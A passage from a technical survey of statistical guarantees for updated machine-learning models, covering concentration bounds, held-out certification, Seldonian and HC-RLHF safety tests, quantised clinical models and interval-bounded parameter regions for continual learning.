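A limit on the failure rate also doesn't limit how severe the failures are. If φ is 1 whenever a chatbot complies with a harmful request, a rude joke and working instructions for a weapon count equally, so an update can make a model's failures much worse without changing its failure rate. The number of failures also depends on usage. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures daily.

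Making φ a measure of damage helps only partly. Suppose a single answer can cause up to $1 million of damage and 1,000 tests show none. The rule of three bounds the share of harmful answers at about 0.3%, so the certificate can only bound the average damage at about $3,000 per answer. The sample contains no information about how bad an unseen failure would be, so the calculation has to use the full $1 million for each one. Even a low bound on average damage doesn't distinguish a thousand small losses from one loss a thousand times larger.

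### Scores without an upper limit

Language models are usually trained to reduce cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a bounded range, does not apply. Chebyshev's inequality requires the variance, which is unknown.

A few enormous scores can dominate such an average and still be absent from the sample. Suppose φ is 0 for most inputs but 100,000 for one input in 10,000, so the population risk is 10. A sample of 1,000 contains none of these rare inputs about 90% of the time, and then the empirical risk and the sample variance are both zero. The central limit theorem applies to this distribution, but it only describes the limit as N grows, and 1,000 examples are far too few here. For any N, one can construct a distribution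 with rarer and larger scores for which the normal formula fails in the same way. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues accept the formula as a practical estimate for large samples, but exclude it from their formal guarantees.

They clip unbounded scores instead. Clipping replaces every score above an upper limit U with U, and every score below a lower limit L with L:

φ_clip = max(L, min(φ, U))

The clipped score has a known range, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with a margin of (U − L)√(ln(1/β)/(2N)). The certificate then covers the average of φ_clip, which can be far below the average of φ. In the example above, clipping at 20 reduces the population risk from 10 to 0.002, so a certificate for the clipped risk would be correct but would leave out nearly all of the loss.

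A lower U gives a smaller margin but takes more off the high scores, which can make the average too low. With 1,000 examples and L = 0, the margin is 0.19 for U = 5 and 0.77 for U = 20. The issuer has to fix U before looking at the scores, and the certificate should state it. Raising low scores to L doesn't hide high scores in this way, since it can only increase the average.

A clipped certificate still limits how often large scores occur. If φ is never negative and its clipped average is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ/U of inputs can score U or more. With δ = 1 and U = 20, the limit is 5% of inputs. The certificate does not limit how far above 20 those inputs can score.

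### When each example needs its own certificate

Some properties require sampling at two levels. A language model's answer can change when a user makes a typo or lays out a question differently, so the issuer needs to sample many questions and many versions of each. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied such random changes in classification tasks. They updated each model by subtracting the estimated shift that the changes cause in its outputs, then certified the updated model.

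A question earns its own certificate if the model answers at least a share 1 − q of its altered versions correctly. (The paper writes φ for q and ψ for β.) If s of N held-out questions earn one, then with probability at least 1 − β the accuracy on altered versions of new questions is at least

(1 − q) × (s/N − √(ln(2/β)/(2N)))

or zero if the bracket is negative. The bracket is a Hoeffding lower bound on the share of all questions that would earn a certificate. The model answers each of those correctly in at least a share 1 − q of versions, and the formula counts all other questions as failures.

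The experiments used q = 10% and β = 5%, and reserved 15% of the 200 questions per task for this step, so N was 30 and the margin is 24.8 percentage points. Even if all 30 questions are certified, the guaranteed accuracy is only 0.9 × 75.2% = 67.7%, and if 7 or fewer are certified, it is zero. The exact binomial bound would raise the best case to 81% without any new data.

The tests with typos and stray markup use 200 versions of each question, but N is still 30 because versions of the same question are not independent examples. Using N = 6,000 would wrongly shrink the margin to 1.8 points. More questions would help, but with q = 10%, the guarantee can never exceed 90%.

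For the language model Qwen-3-8B with altered formatting, the update raised the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues could guarantee, averaged over tasks, from 2.0% to 37.9% when they used Chebyshev's inequality for the individual questions. With Hoeffding's inequality, the guarantee rose only from 0% to 15.1%. Chebyshev's inequality gives the higher guarantee here because the effect of the changes varies much less than its full range would allow, and because the allowed failure rate of 10% is high enough to keep the margin moderate.

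The formula treats the certificate for each question as certainly true. In the experiments, however, the team estimated the range of the changes from a sample of altered versions, so some certificates could be false. Suppose that a question which does not deserve a certificate has at most a probability γ of getting one by chance. The share of questions that deserve one is then at least the share that get one, minus γ, and the guarantee becomes

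(1 − q) × (s/N − √(ln(2/β)/(2N)) − γ)

With γ = 1% and all 30 questions certified, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 67.7% to 66.8%. Requiring all 30 certificates to be true at once would weaken the guarantee much more, because it could add as much as 30 × 1% = 30 percentage points to the failure probability.

This correction works only if the issuer draws new alterations for each question. In the formatting tests, all the held-out questions of a task shared the same 30 formats. If those formats happened to be easy, many certificates could be false at once, and neither β nor γ would account for that risk.

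## Certifying one updated model on held-out data

The bounds in the previous section apply to a model that the issuer fixed before drawing the certification sample. But the issuer often has a single set of examples and needs some of them to train and choose the model. The issuer then usually splits the set, using one part for all training and selection and the other for a single final test.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework on this idea. They call a learning algorithm Seldonian if it guarantees that the chance of returning a model with a population risk above δ is at most β. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and chooses β, and the algorithm's designer must ensure that the guarantee holds. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed changes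 that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials for each amount of data, and it could often improve the treatment after one to five months of data.

### From the split to the release

Suppose the firm with the abusive-message classifier now has 1,000 labelled messages that it hasn't used for fine-tuning. It sets aside 200 for choosing between versions and 800 for the certificate. It should split the messages at random but keep related ones together. If one user wrote ten near-identical messages, all ten should go in the same set, or the certificate data will include near-copies of messages the firm used to choose a version.

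The firm can use the first part however it likes, including to compare training recipes, adjust settings and discard versions, as long as it doesn't look at the other 800 messages. It makes sense for the firm to consider the later test when choosing a version. With 800 messages and β = 5%, the firm can certify a 5% error limit only if the classifier makes at most 29 errors. A version with a true error rate of 4.5% meets the limit but would pass only about 13% of the time, while a version with a rate of 3% would pass 87% of the time. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the later test's formula and sample size in the selection step to predict whether each candidate will pass.

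The firm then freezes the chosen version, including the parameters and anything else that affects the score, such as numerical precision, prompt instructions and the cut-off for flagging a message. It also fixes φ, δ, β and the bound. After both steps, it runs the model on the 800 messages and computes one upper limit. If the limit is at most δ, the firm releases the model. Otherwise, the procedure returns "no solution found".

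That second outcome has to be possible for two reasons, according to *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst website by the framework's developers. A user can ask for something unattainable, such as a model that meets several definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy together, or can demand high confidence from very little data. An algorithm that always returned a model would violate its guarantee in such cases. If the test fails, the firm can keep its old classifier, but the failure does not show that the old classifier meets the limit.

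*RubricWorld* (2026) applies a similar rule to changes in the written rubric a language model uses to grade answers. A change has to pass an exact binomial test showing that it repairs the intended fault often enough, and further tests showing that it rarely spoils grades in other categories. If it fails any test, the old rubric stays in place. The added repair test prevents harmless but useless changes from being released.

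When the test part is small, a single answer can decide the outcome. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested rules for when a language model should decline to answer. It chose the cut-offs on a tuning set, froze them, and divided β = 10% equally between two risks, one of which had a limit of 50%. For the model Gemma 2 2B, a rule with 6 failures in 22 passed with an upper bound of 47%, while a rule with 7 failures in 22 did not pass because its upper bound was 52%.

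A firm that has passed the test may want to retrain on all 1,000 messages, since more data usually gives a better model. The retrained model would be a different θ′, and the certificate would not cover it.

### Why the split makes a simple bound valid

The 800 certification messages had no influence on the firm's choice of θ′, so they can be treated as if they were drawn after θ′ was fixed. For this θ′, the exact binomial bound fails with probability at most β. The same holds for every other θ′ that the selection part could have led to, so the procedure as a whole also fails with probability at most β.

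A false release occurs when the population risk is above δ but the computed upper limit is at or below δ. The upper limit is then below the true risk, which happens with probability at most β under the bound. This argument holds regardless of the network's size, the training method, or how many versions the firm compared on the selection part.

The share of false certificates among those issued can still be far higher than β. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, a recipe produces 900 bad classifiers, with error rates just over 5%, and 100 good ones, with error rates of 3%. With 200 test messages per run, a bad classifier passes 2.6% of the time and a good one 28%. The firm would release about 24 bad classifiers and 28 good ones. Nearly half of the certificates would be false, even though only 2.4% of the runs end in a false certificate.

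Methods that reuse held-out data over many rounds can reduce the number of examples needed, but they don't give a tighter bound on the same model's error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proves that one such method's certificates are never tighter than the exact binomial bound for a model fixed in advance.

### Choosing the best of K on the test part

The guarantee fails if the firm uses the test part to choose among versions. Suppose it has trained 20 versions, all with a true error rate just over 5%, and tests each on the same 200 messages. Each version has a 2.6% chance of passing by making 4 errors or fewer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.974²⁰, or about 41%. The firm would then release a version that passed by chance, with a certificate whose stated failure probability is 5%.

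The simplest correction is a union bound, also known as a Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. If the firm tests each of K versions with a failure probability of β/K, the chance of any false certificate among them is at most K × β/K = β. This holds even though the firm tests all versions on the same messages and they may make many of the same errors.

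With 20 versions, the error probability allowed for each test is 5%/20 = 0.25%. On 200 messages, a version then passes only if it makes 2 errors or fewer, instead of 4, and a version with a true error rate of 3% has a 6% chance of passing. The correction has less effect on larger samples. In Hoeffding's formula, it replaces ln(1/β) with ln(K/β), where K is the number of versions. With 1,000 examples, the margin therefore grows from 3.9 percentage points for one version to 5.5 for 20 and 7.0 for 1,000. K has to include every version the firm tested, including those it discarded.

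The table compares three ways of using 1,000 messages to certify a 5% limit.

| Use of the messages | Errors allowed | Chance that a given version with 3% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test one version, fixed beforehand, on all 1,000 | 38 | 94% |
| Choose on 200, test the winner on 800 | 29 | 87%, if chosen |
| Test 20 versions on all 1,000, with β/20 each | 31 | 62% |

Splitting works better if several of the versions are good, because the firm is then likely to choose one of them. Suppose instead that only one of the 20 is good and the rest have a 5% error rate. On 200 messages the good version makes about 6 errors and the others about 10 each, but at least one of those 19 may well make fewer errors than the good version, so testing all 20 can be the better plan.

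*StepCOPS* (2026) combines both methods for choosing among K language models. It uses one part of the data to propose a minimum quality score for each model, and a separate part to test whether the model falls below that score too often. It applies Holm's correction, which tests the model with the strongest evidence at β/K, the next at β/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first model that fails. The overall failure probability is still at most β. Holm's correction doesn't make it easier to certify the first model, but it can certify more models after that, so the issuer can choose the most useful of them.

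An issuer that can rank the versions before the test can instead test them in that order, each at the full β, and stop at the first failure. It issues a false certificate only if the first bad version in the order passes, which happens with probability at most β.

### HC-RLHF

Chat models are usually fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian safety test to RLHF and called the result HC-RLHF.

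The method builds on Safe RLHF, which keeps helpfulness and harm apart. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The cost model C learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where people have marked one answer, y⁺, as more harmful than the other, y⁻. It treats the probability of that verdict as

1/(1 + exp(C(x, y⁻) − C(x, y⁺)))

so a cost difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. In the notation used here, φ is the cost of the model's answer to a prompt, and R(θ′) is the average cost over all prompts and answers. Safe RLHF tries to keep this average below a threshold during training, but doesn't guarantee the result.

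The formula uses only differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well, and a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out but still use zero as the dividing line between safe and harmful. Also, whatever the threshold, the average cost can fall below it even when many answers are harmful, if the others score low enough.

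HC-RLHF trains the language model for the highest reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + κ × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ δ

The factor κ is the sum of two terms:

κ = 4t_B/√B + 2t_N/√N

Here B is the batch size in training, N is the number of examples in the later safety test, and the two values of t come from Student's t distribution. The first term allows for noise in small batches and for the risk that a long search finds a model that only appears to meet the constraint. The second term is twice the margin that the safety test will add. The team found the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. During training, an adjustable penalty on cost rises while the model violates the constraint.

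The constraint is considerably more pessimistic than the safety test. With N = 4,000 and β = 10%, the test adds a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. With a batch of 128 answers, for example, κ is about 0.5, so the constraint requires about 25 times as much margin as the test.

After training, the method computes the average cost on the held-out examples and adds the t margin. It returns the model if this upper limit is at most δ, and "no solution found" otherwise. The printed algorithm compares the limit with zero without first subtracting δ from the costs, which is correct only for δ = 0.

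By the theorem, HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most β if the cost estimates are normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. With 4,000 examples, the average will usually be close to normal unless a few very large costs dominate it.

Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that works for any distribution of bounded costs. The cost model's raw scores are unbounded, so the issuer would have to clip them. If the clipped costs covered a range of 40 units with a standard deviation of 5, the margin with 4,000 examples would be 0.68 units instead of 0.10. That increase seems modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on normality.

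### What the HC-RLHF experiments support

The team fine-tuned the openly available models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. Models trained with HC-RLHF gave fewer harmful answers than those trained with Safe RLHF, as scored by the trained reward and cost models. Where both versions gave safe answers, the HC-RLHF version received the higher reward in 70% of cases for Llama3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

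A GPT-4 model also compared the two Llama versions for harmlessness on 100 new prompts. It preferred the HC-RLHF answer 46 times and the Safe RLHF answer 29 times, and rated the other 25 as ties. Two equally harmless models would show a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

To check the guarantee itself, the team ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples, a threshold of zero and β = 10%. It then measured each resulting model on a large held-out set. None of the 30 was unsafe. If the trials were independent, the exact binomial bound for no failures in 30 would be

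1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

at 95% confidence, which is just below the target of 10%. With one failure, the limit would have been 14.9%.

But the trials were not independent. The team created the 30 datasets by bootstrap resampling (drawing with replacement) from the same existing data, so the datasets overlap, and a peculiarity of the original data could affect all of them. If the team resampled before splitting the data, copies of the same prompt could also have ended up in both the training set and the safety test. The 9.5% is therefore at best a rough guide to the failure rate on fresh data.

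The safety test also passed every candidate. The experiment shows that the pessimistic training produced models well within the limit, but not whether the test would reject a model that exceeds it. A harder check would submit models with an average cost just above the threshold, where false passes are most likely, and count how many pass.

In another experiment, the team varied the threshold for Llama3.2-3B, where a lower threshold is stricter. They used 72,000 training examples and reserved 4,000 for the safety test.

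| Threshold δ | Safe RLHF model safe? | HC-RLHF model safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | Yes | Yes |
| −7 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 | No | Yes |
| −12 | No | Yes |

Each entry comes from a single trial, as the paper acknowledges. One success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Even if the five HC-RLHF runs were independent trials of one procedure, they would only show that the failure rate is at most 45%. The pattern fits the design, since HC-RLHF aims below the threshold and Safe RLHF aims at it. The guarantee comes from the held-out test, so an issuer could also train with Safe RLHF, aim lower, apply the same test and get an equally valid guarantee.

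### Certifying quantised clinical models

Quantisation, which stores parameters with fewer bits, can change individual decisions even when the average accuracy stays the same. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, certified how often quantised models' decisions differ from those of the original models. The 11 language models they studied, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each accepted or rejected pieces of information that another model had extracted from patient case reports.

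Here φ is 1 if the quantised model's decision differs from the original's and 0 otherwise. The certificate therefore covers only the effect of compression, and a medical error that both models make counts as agreement. The quantised model handles a case only if its scores for "accept" and "reject" are far enough apart. Otherwise the system passes the case to the original model. The certificate limits disagreement to 5% of the cases that the quantised model handles, applied separately to accepted and rejected items.

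The separate limits matter because a low overall average can hide a high disagreement rate in the less common decision. With a single limit for all decisions, the 4-bit version of OpenBioLLM-70B met the 5% target overall but disagreed with the original in 17.4% of its rejections.

Lazem and Teahan had 2,500 decisions from 2,484 patients and reserved half for a final evaluation. They used 250 of the other 1,250 to list 50 possible cut-offs for the gap between the scores. The remaining 1,000 formed the certification sample. Two decisions about the same patient may not be independent, so they kept only one per patient, which left 996.

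They then computed an exact binomial bound for every cut-off and chose the lowest one that met the target. Since they made this choice on the certification sample, they needed a union bound. It covers 50 cut-offs, two kinds of decision and two quantisation methods, so with β = 10% each test gets

10%/(50 × 2 × 2) = 0.05%

At this level, certifying a 5% limit requires at least 149 decisions with no disagreements, compared with 45 for a single test at β = 10%. The certificate for the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-72B is based on 6 disagreements in 406 acceptances, which gives an upper limit of 4.6%, and 3 in 565 rejections, which gives an upper limit of 2.4%.

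If no cut-off passes, the original model makes all decisions of that kind. This happened with rejections for four of the 11 models. BioMistral-7B rejected only 4 of the 1,250 items, far too few to certify anything close to 5%. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B rejected 145, but too many of those decisions differed from the original model's.

The main results in the paper come from a second analysis, which uses all 1,250 decisions both to set the cut-offs and to compute the bounds. It also keeps repeat patients and does not correct for choosing between the two quantisation methods. Lazem and Teahan call it a "higher-power" estimate and state that the formal guarantee applies only to the split-sample version. The table shows the running cost for four of the models as a percentage of the original's. The cost is 25% if the 4-bit model handles every case, and it rises with each case passed to the original.

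| Model | Analysis that reuses data | Split-sample certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 26.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 33.9% | 40.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 40.2% | 48.4% |

Across the 11 models, the median difference is 1.0 percentage point, and the largest is 8.2 points, for MMed-Llama-3-8B. In the analysis that reuses data, this model could keep its most confident rejections because 162 decisions contained no disagreement. Under the split-sample certificate, no cut-off passed, so the original model had to handle all rejections. Part of the difference comes from the smaller sample and the stricter β, so it reflects what is lost by requiring a valid guarantee more than the error in the other analysis. For most of the models that loss is small, so there is little reason to rely on the version without a guarantee.

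The 10% failure probability applies to one model at one risk limit. If a hospital compares all 11 certificates and installs the cheapest model, it is again choosing the best of K, and the probability that that model's certificate is false could exceed 10%. Dividing β by another 11 would correct for this, but it would raise the minimum number of decisions without a disagreement from 149 to 195.

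## Certifying every update inside a region of parameters

A held-out test certifies one fixed model, so a firm that retrains its classifier every week needs a new test every week. A certificate for a locally invariant domain (LID), which is a region of parameters, also covers every later model whose parameters stay inside that region, without a new test. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute LIDs that are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

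A box contains infinitely many models, so the issuer can't run them all on the certification sample. The issuer needs a single calculation that covers every model in the box.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by replacing each number in the network with a range. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used IBP to cover small changes to an input, such as altered pixels in an image. For a LID, the input stays fixed and the parameters vary.

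Consider a network with three parameters and the input x = 2. Its hidden value is h = max(0, w × x). The score of the correct class is u₁ × h, and the score of the wrong class is u₂ × h. With w = 1, u₁ = 1.5 and u₂ = 1, the scores are 3 and 2, so the network picks the correct class. Now let each parameter move by up to 0.1 in either direction:

- h lies between 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 1.1 × 2 = 2.2
- the correct class scores between 1.4 × 1.8 = 2.52 and 1.6 × 2.2 = 3.52
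- the wrong class scores between 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42

The lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of the wrong one, so every model in the box gets this example right.

If the parameters can move by 0.2, the same calculation gives a lowest correct score of 2.08 and a highest wrong score of 2.88. IBP can no longer rule out an error, although no model in the box makes one. Both scores use the same h, so the correct class wins whenever u₁ is larger than u₂, and u₁ is at least 1.3 while u₂ is at most 1.2. But IBP bounds each score separately, using h = 1.6 for the correct score and h = 2.4 for the wrong one. In this network it can certify movements of up to 0.11, while the true limit is 0.25.

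In a larger network, IBP repeats these steps layer by layer. It works with any activation function that never decreases, such as the max(0, ·) used here. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a fast formula for products of ranges that is slightly looser (it gives 2.48 instead of the 2.52 above) and takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

Let φ_IBP(T, x, y) be 1 if IBP can't rule out an error on (x, y) somewhere in the box T, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the sample is

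B̂(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ_IBP(T, xᵢ, yᵢ)

No model in T can have an empirical risk above B̂(T).

### Searching for a large box

A bigger box leaves more room for learning, so the search looks for the largest box whose B̂(T) stays within the limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turn this into an optimisation of

size(T) + λ × (δ − B̂(T))

where λ is a penalty that is never negative. The search alternates between two steps. It adjusts the limits of the box to increase the whole expression, then raises λ if the box violates the threshold or lowers it if there is room to spare. (The update rules printed in the paper have the opposite signs, which would shrink the box.) An error count changes in jumps and gives the search no direction to follow, so the search replaces it with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The last box may still violate the limit. The team therefore recomputes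 the bound with the real error count afterwards, and the certificate rests on that calculation.

The largest box is often not the most useful. In one run on images of handwritten digits, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that let the network learn a second task best appeared early. The team suspects that the search mostly widens the limits on parameters that have little effect on the output and leaves the decisive parameters almost no room to change. The team therefore saves boxes during the search and stops it early.

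A few examples from the second task help a lot in choosing which parameters to hold fixed. The team used them to find the parameters that matter most for that task and held the other 82.5% fixed, which raised accuracy on the task from 20% to 73%. Without such examples, choosing which parameters to hold fixed raised it to 39% at best.

Once the box is final, a projection after each training step enforces it by moving every parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit. If a step gives the tiny network w = 1.25, u₁ = 1.45 and u₂ = 0.7, projecting to the 0.1 box changes w to 1.1 and u₂ to 0.9 and leaves u₁ at 1.45. When several boxes are available, the training program can use the closest one or the one with the best result on the new task.

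### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced the idea of training inside a box, in a method called InterContiNet. For each new task, InterContiNet first trains the centre of the box. It then takes the widest box that fits inside the previous one and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the model's accuracy. In one experiment, the model was 95.3% accurate on its first task. With the share set at 95%, the method's guarantee is at least 0.95 × 95.3% = 90.5% accuracy on that task during all later training.

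This guarantee has no correction for finite samples. It covers only the training examples, as the paper states, and the program estimates even the accuracy on those from a running average over the last few batches. The issuer could fix this by computing B̂(T) for the finished box on examples not used in training and adding a margin.

The guarantee can also be far from the actual result. With the share set at only 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout training.

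Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for accepting any valid box instead of looking for a large one. Its boxes tend to collapse, and its published settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, which they attribute to loose interval bounds. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with their method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training. A later method, *HINT* (2024), uses a second network to generate the boxes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider its guarantee not strictly sound, because nothing firmly limits changes to the second network's parameters.

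### One bound for every model in the box

B̂(T) describes only N examples. If the issuer fixes the box before drawing the certification sample, a single statistical bound is enough to extend it to the population for all the infinitely many models in T.

Let θ* be the model in T with the highest population risk. Nobody knows which model this is, but it depends only on T and the population P, so the draw of the sample doesn't affect it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to θ* as it would to any model fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − β,

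R(θ*) ≤ R̂(θ*) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

Every model θ′ in T has a population risk of at most R(θ*), and the empirical risk of θ* is at most B̂(T). So, with the same probability, every θ′ in T satisfies

R(θ′) ≤ B̂(T) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

If T has no single worst model, the same argument works with models whose risk is arbitrarily close to the supremum. The box meets the threshold if B̂(T) is at most δ minus the margin. The exact binomial bound works in the same way, because it rises with the number of errors and θ* can't make more errors on the sample than the IBP error count.

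Neither the size of the network nor the number of models in the box appears in the margin. The guarantee also covers updates that someone chooses after seeing the certification sample, so the issuer could publish the sample and let customers train on it, as long as their models stay in T.

However, a good score on the sample doesn't give such a customer a better guarantee. Suppose N is 1,000, B̂(T) is 6%, and a customer trains on the sample until the model makes no errors on it. The certificate still guarantees only a population risk of at most 6% + 3.9% = 9.9%, rather than 0% + 3.9%, because the argument compares all models with the worst one and doesn't relate each model's population risk to its own score.

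### A box that the certification sample has shaped

The argument fails if the issuer searches for the box on the same examples. The worst model then depends on the sample, and its errors can fall on exactly the inputs the sample lacks.

Suppose every abusive message consists of one insult, and 10,000 insults are equally common. A classifier has one weight for each insult and flags a message if the weight for its insult is positive. All the weights start at 1, so the classifier makes no errors. The issuer draws 200 messages and searches for the largest box in which no model makes an error on them. The messages contain at most 200 different insults, so at least 9,800 weights have no effect on the sample, and the box can extend from −1 to 3 in each of them.

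B̂(T) is zero, and Hoeffding's formula gives a limit of 8.7% for every model in the box. But the box contains a model in which all those 9,800 weights are negative, and that model misses at least 98% of abusive messages. This happens with every sample, so a procedure with a stated failure probability of 5% always fails. Real networks share parameters between inputs, which makes such an extreme result unlikely, but any search that rewards a larger box favours parameters that the sample doesn't test. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) gives a one-parameter construction in which choosing the model after seeing the test examples invalidates a bound of this kind.

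The issuer can solve this problem by freezing the box and then drawing another 200 messages. About 196 will contain an insult whose weight can be negative. IBP will count each of these as a possible error, and the box will fail. The issuer can use any data for the search, including the training set, as long as the final calculation uses new examples.

An issuer can test several saved boxes on one sample if it fitted them on other data and divides β among them, as with several versions of a model. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) proves simultaneous bounds of this type for candidates specified on development data, and these bounds hold even when the candidates share the calibration examples. Saving a box every 20 steps in a search of 200 steps, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did for the digit tasks, produces 10 boxes. With 1,000 examples, dividing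 β among 10 boxes increases Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points.

The issuer needs this correction only if it keeps the boxes that pass and discards the rest. If it releases the whole collection only when every box passes, each test can use the full β. The worst model in the collection is again one fixed model, and the collection can't pass unless the box containing that model passes.

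The issuer can also avoid the correction by fitting one box, making smaller nested copies of it, and testing them from smallest to largest, as with ranked versions of a model.

Other bounds hold for all models at once, so they remain valid even for a box that the sample has shaped. They cost much more. One that *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) uses has the term

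3 √(ln(2/β)/(2N))

which comes to 28.8 percentage points for 200 examples and β = 5%, and the bound adds a further term that depends on how flexible the network is.

### From 3% errors to a 10% threshold

Suppose a classifier gets 3% of examples wrong, and its owner wants a box of parameters in which no model gets more than 10% wrong. Without sampling error, the worst-case error in the box could be up to 7 percentage points higher than the classifier's. The margin for sampling error reduces this allowance.

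The table shows how high B̂(T) can be at β = 5%. The last two columns give the width of the permitted box as a share of its width without a margin. These widths are illustrative and based on B̂(T) rising linearly from 3% to 10% as the box widens.

| N | Highest B̂(T), Hoeffding | Highest B̂(T), exact binomial | Box width, Hoeffding | Box width, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.3% | 6.0% (12 errors) | No box | 43% |
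| 1,000 | 6.1% | 8.4% (84 errors) | 45% | 77% |
| 15,000 | 9.0% | 9.6% (1,439 errors) | 86% | 94% |

With 200 examples, Hoeffding's bound doesn't certify even the unchanged model, because the model's 3% error rate is above the 1.3% the bound allows. The exact bound allows 12 possible errors, so the box can be a little under half the full width.

The search should aim below these limits. If IBP would count a possible error on 8.4% of all inputs, the box passes the test with 1,000 examples only about half the time, compared with about 96% of the time if the rate is 7%.

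### Held-out data in the method and in the experiments

In their theory, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require a held-out sample and subtract a margin from the threshold, but their printed algorithms do not follow this procedure. The basic algorithm draws a dataset for each task, trains the model on it and then uses the same dataset to search for the box. This reuse would be harmless if a separate sample supported the final certificate, but the algorithm has no such step.

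Another version keeps a buffer of old examples. When learning stalls, it draws 200 examples per earlier task from the buffer and computes a new box around the current parameters. For every task, the printed algorithm draws a separate sample for the buffer, but for the first task it stores the training set instead. Even when the buffer holds a separate sample, the new box depends on the 200 examples, so they can't also certify it by the worst-model argument.

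Hoeffding's margin depends on the number of examples used in the final calculation, not the number stored in the buffer. If the calculation uses 200 examples, the margin for one task is 8.7 percentage points, even with the team's largest buffer, which held 15,000.

It is unclear whether the guarantees in the published plots include any margin. The formula for the final certificate is a plain average over the examples, and the paper gives no β for the plots. It is safest to read the guarantees as worst-case results for the examples used. Applying them to the population would require a margin and fresh data.

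### Digits, photographs and hate speech

With that reservation, the experiments show how much room for learning the boxes leave. In Split-MNIST, a small network with two convolutional layers learns the ten handwritten digits in five pairs. The team compared three settings, averaging results over 100 runs. When the network was told which pair a digit came from, all the continual learning methods learned new pairs and retained the old ones. When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, or only say whether a digit was odd or even, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. In both of these harder settings, the boxes were competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. With the largest buffer, they also did better than A-GEM, a method that replays old examples, at choosing among all the digits.

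Split-CIFAR uses photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The team trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first pair of classes, then updated only its final part. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, their method was consistently more accurate than the others, though its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others achieved in practice. All methods did poorly when the network had to choose among all the classes.

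For hate speech, the team took embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from five large models, including one from OpenAI. It trained a single linear layer on embeddings of comments from the Jigsaw dataset, computed boxes for that layer, and then updated it on five other hate-speech datasets. On the new data, the constrained updates were sometimes slightly less accurate than unconstrained ones and sometimes as accurate or more so. The worst-case accuracy on Jigsaw stayed high enough to be informative. In a similar test on sentiment in several languages, the results were close to those of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that penalises changes to important parameters but provides no guarantees.

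The hate-speech certificates limit balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and the accuracy on other texts. This changes the margin, because the rarer class counts for half the result. If 100 of 1,000 examples are hateful, Hoeffding's inequality gives

√(ln(1/β)/2 × (1/(4 × 100) + 1/(4 × 900))) = 6.5 percentage points

at β = 5%, compared with 3.9 for ordinary accuracy. An issuer who used the ordinary formula would understate the margin by 2.6 points.

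In the photograph and text experiments, the guarantee covers changes only to the last part of the system, not to the network that produces the embeddings. These results therefore don't show that one can certify the fine-tuning of a whole language model.

### Loose intervals and small samples

A certificate can be weak because the sample is small or because B̂(T) is far above the real worst case. More data helps only with the first problem. With a million examples, the margin would be almost zero, but in the tiny network IBP would still count as possible an error that no model in the region makes.

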